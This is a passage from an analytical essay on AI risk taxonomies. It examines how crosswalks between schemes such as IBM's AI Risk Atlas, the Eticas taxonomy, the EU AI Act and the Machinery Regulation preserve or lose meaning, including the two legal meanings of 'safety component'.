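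IBM's researchers built on the machine-readable vocabulary, while those at Nokia Bell Labs needed only the five questions, which they checked with AI practitioners and compliance experts. This is a modest example of one scheme adapted by two groups, and it suggests that a few plain questions are easier to reuse than a vocabulary of hundreds of terms.

However, both teams are corporate research groups, and Golpayegani and colleagues name no regulator among the users. Citation counts would miss officials and compliance officers who used the scheme without publishing anything. Regulators may therefore use it more than the counts suggest, but there is no evidence either way.

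The W3C community group that adopted the vocabularies is a closer parallel to the museum. Its members had built a vocabulary for data protection, and they discussed whether AI belonged in it before agreeing to widen its scope and split it into modules. The Eticas taxonomy comes from one of the few studies that reuse AIRO through the group's vocabulary.

The MIT taxonomies have more users, who have sorted governance documents, news stories, incidents and developers' model cards with them. These projects address different questions, but researchers ran nearly all of them. The audit firm Eticas aims at a wider audience. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe a system in which an auditor records a finding once, then produces a public summary, a client report and a regulatory submission from the same record. The record would be a standardised form in Star and Griesemer's sense if a regulator and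 a client both acted on it, but the published example used benchmark data and involved no regulator or client.

A useful study would follow one set of records from the provider that writes them to a hospital deciding whether to buy the product and an inspector deciding whether to open a case. The researcher could note what each of them had to add or ignore.

### What crosswalks preserve and lose

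Groups can also keep their own schemes and translate between them with a crosswalk, a table that maps the categories of one scheme onto those of another. Many crosswalks use match types from SKOS, a W3C standard for publishing vocabularies. Suppose an analyst has filed some cases under category A and wants to move them to category B:

| Match | How B relates to A | What the analyst can do | What gets lost |
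|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | B covers the same cases | Carry a count across in either direction | Differences in duties and testing methods |
| Broader | B covers all of A's cases and others | Move every case to B | The detail that set A's cases apart |
| Narrower | B covers only some of A's cases | Treat A's count as an upper limit for B | The count itself, unless someone rereads the cases |
| Partial | Each covers cases that the other leaves out | Say that the topics are similar | Any reliable count |

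SKOS has no separate label for partial matches between categories. In practice, people label them "close" if the categories are similar enough to interchange in some applications, or "related" if the connection is looser.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues mapped a risk that Eticas used to call PII (personally identifiable information) leakage to both IBM's AI Risk Atlas and the EU AI Act. The Atlas groups risks by whether they arise in training data, inference (when someone runs the model), output, non-technical matters or agents. They recorded its entry "revealing personal information in output" as an exact match. For the Act, they recorded a narrower match, Article 15(5), which concerns attacks on confidentiality.

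Suppose an auditor logs 40 leaks under the Eticas category, and attackers caused ten of them. All 40 also fit IBM's entry. For Article 15(5), the total gives only an upper limit on the number of relevant cases, so the auditor has to reread the log to find the ten. A regulator who starts with the ten attacks can file them all as leaks but learns nothing about the other 30.

Even the exact match ended when version 3.0.0 of the Eticas taxonomy renamed the category "sensitive information leakage" and widened it to include confidential and proprietary data. If a company's chatbot reveals a secret recipe, the leak now fits the Eticas category but not IBM's entry on personal information. The old identifier redirects to the new one, so anyone who follows it without checking the version would overcount personal leaks. Eticas guards against this by recording which version each audit used.

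Another exact match looks wrong by the firm's own criterion. Galdon Clavell and colleagues avoid equating harms with activities, because an unfair outcome, for example, is a different kind of thing from an instruction to assess impacts. Yet they match PII leakage exactly to control A.6 of AIUC-1, a standard that companies can be audited against, and A.6 requires companies to prevent such leaks. A company could have the control in place and still leak data, so the match helps readers find the relevant rule but can't be used to count leaks.

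A crosswalk can also obscure what the law requires. Eticas maps "disparate impact on protected groups" to two parts of the AI Act, the ban on social scoring and the data rules for high-risk systems, and records both as close matches. Someone who filters the crosswalk for the EU would see two similar links, although the first provision prohibits a practice and the second regulates how providers manage their data.

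### Mapping through a hub

Linking every pair of Eticas's 18 outside frameworks directly would take 153 crosswalks (18 × 17 / 2), while linking each framework to the Eticas taxonomy takes only 18. But errors build up when an analyst uses the Eticas taxonomy to translate between two of the other frameworks.

Suppose one framework's category covers a share *p* of the cases in a hub category, and another's covers a share *q*. The share of the hub's cases that both are certain to cover is only:

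*p* + *q* − 1, or zero if that is negative

Two categories linked to the same hub category may each cover 80% of it but have only 60% of it in common. If each covers 50%, they may have no cases in common. For this reason, SKOS lets software chain exact matches but not close ones.

Mapping one taxonomy onto another also takes judgement. The Eticas crosswalk shows no link between its agentic AI category and the MIT taxonomy, although MIT has a subdomain for multi-agent risks and Eticas has a sub-group called "multi-agent integrity". The crosswalk shows a close match with AIR 2024, yet the accompanying discussion doesn't include AIR 2024 among the frameworks that cover agents directly. Eticas's auditors make the mappings by hand and call them tentative. If a second team mapped a sample without seeing the first team's answers, their agreement would show how far to trust the rest.

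Crosswalks between lists of uses can also mislead because the categories contain conditions. Annex III's recruitment entry covers hiring by any employer. OMB's category covers only federal employment, applies only where the AI is a principal basis for a decision, and includes matters such as pay and promotion, which Annex III lists separately. The two categories match only partially, but a table that pairs "employment" with "employment" will make the match look exact.

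### Two meanings of "safety component"

The term "safety component" confused some practitioners in the study of a self-service questionnaire, which shows what happens when people assume that terms match exactly because the words are the same.

The AI Act defines a safety component as one that either fulfils a safety function or would endanger people's health and safety or property if it failed. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation sets four conditions that must all hold: the component is intended for a safety function, it is sold separately, its failure endangers people, and the machine can run without it or with an ordinary part in its place.

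Consider three uses of AI in an industrial press:

| Use of AI | AI Act | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| A camera, sold separately, that stops the press when a hand comes near | Safety component | Safety component |
| The same camera, built in by the press's manufacturer and never sold separately | Safety component | Not a safety component |
| Software that moves the press in normal operation and could crush someone if it failed | Safety component | Not a safety component |

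An engineer who knows machinery law could correctly conclude that the built-in camera isn't a safety component under that law, and then give the wrong answer on a form about the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation addresses such cameras in a separate entry for machines with built-in, self-learning safety systems, so a crosswalk would need at least two of the regulation's entries to cover the AI Act's one term.

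July's amendment connects the two definitions of "safety component" without merging them. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must add AI requirements to machinery law for systems that the AI Act treats as safety components of a machine. Machinery law will therefore have its own definition of the term but impose these duties on systems selected by the AI Act's definition. The requirements will go into the Machinery Regulation's Annex III, which is unrelated to the AI Act's Annex III.

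The meaning of "safety component" in the AI Act is also changing. Narrower wording applies from 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*. Social Europe's opinion piece *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* warns that narrowing it further could take AI-supported braking out of the high-risk category. If a manufacturer misread the term, workers would still have protection, because the existing safety requirements for machinery still apply, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out. But the manufacturer could prepare the wrong paperwork, and an analyst counting "safety components" under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation would be adding up different things.

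### One taxonomy or several

The strongest reason for a common taxonomy is that it makes comparison easier. Without one, a client can't tell whether two auditors checked for the same risks, and a firm that sells the document-ranking tool in Europe, in Colorado and to US agencies has to classify it separately for each.

Sharing a category doesn't by itself make results comparable, though. In the Eticas example, GPT-4's leak rate depended on how many example leaks the tester showed it first, so two honest auditors could report very different figures for the same category. They would need to share a test as well as a category, much as Grinnell needed notebooks in a set format.

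One argument for separate schemes is that each way of sorting risks suits a different job. IBM's Atlas sorts them by stage because developers work in stages, and Eticas sorts them by what can go wrong because auditors plan tests that way. TC260, a Chinese standards committee, sorts them by source. Galdon Clavell and colleagues conclude that no single taxonomy serves all uses, even though they are promoting one themselves.

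Separate taxonomies also make gaps easier to find. Eticas compared its taxonomy with a list of 12 generative AI risks from NIST, the US standards agency. The Eticas taxonomy covered seven directly and four partially, but it had nothing on intellectual property apart from leaks of proprietary information. Eticas would have missed this gap if it had only looked for matches to its own categories, because the missing category would not have come up. If everyone had adopted the Eticas taxonomy, there would have been no other list to check it against.

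A single taxonomy would also make disagreements harder to see. Colorado's legislators listed housing and the EU's didn't, so a taxonomy limited to what both cover would omit tenant screening. One that combined both lists would include it, but a heading like "housing decisions" wouldn't show that the EU had left it out. Similarly, a single category for AI in hiring would hide the dispute over whether AI must be the principal basis for a decision or need only be a factor in it.

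It is probably better to standardise the description of a use and let each authority set its own tiers. A common record could cover what the software is for, who uses it, whom it affects, when in a decision people see its output, and what they do with it. The EU, OMB and Colorado could each apply their own rules to the record, and researchers could compare the results. For the hiring department's ranking tool, the record would include the fact that recruiters open only the top thirty applications, and readers could see which rules treat that as significant. Local users could add their own terms, as in the HIV/AIDS vocabulary.

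Somebody would have to make people fill in the records properly. Grinnell could insist on complete notebooks because collectors and trappers wanted the museum's money or its recognition, and a specimen without a good label was worth little. A provider has no such incentive to record that recruiters never read the other 170 applications, and doing so may well get its system classified as high-risk.
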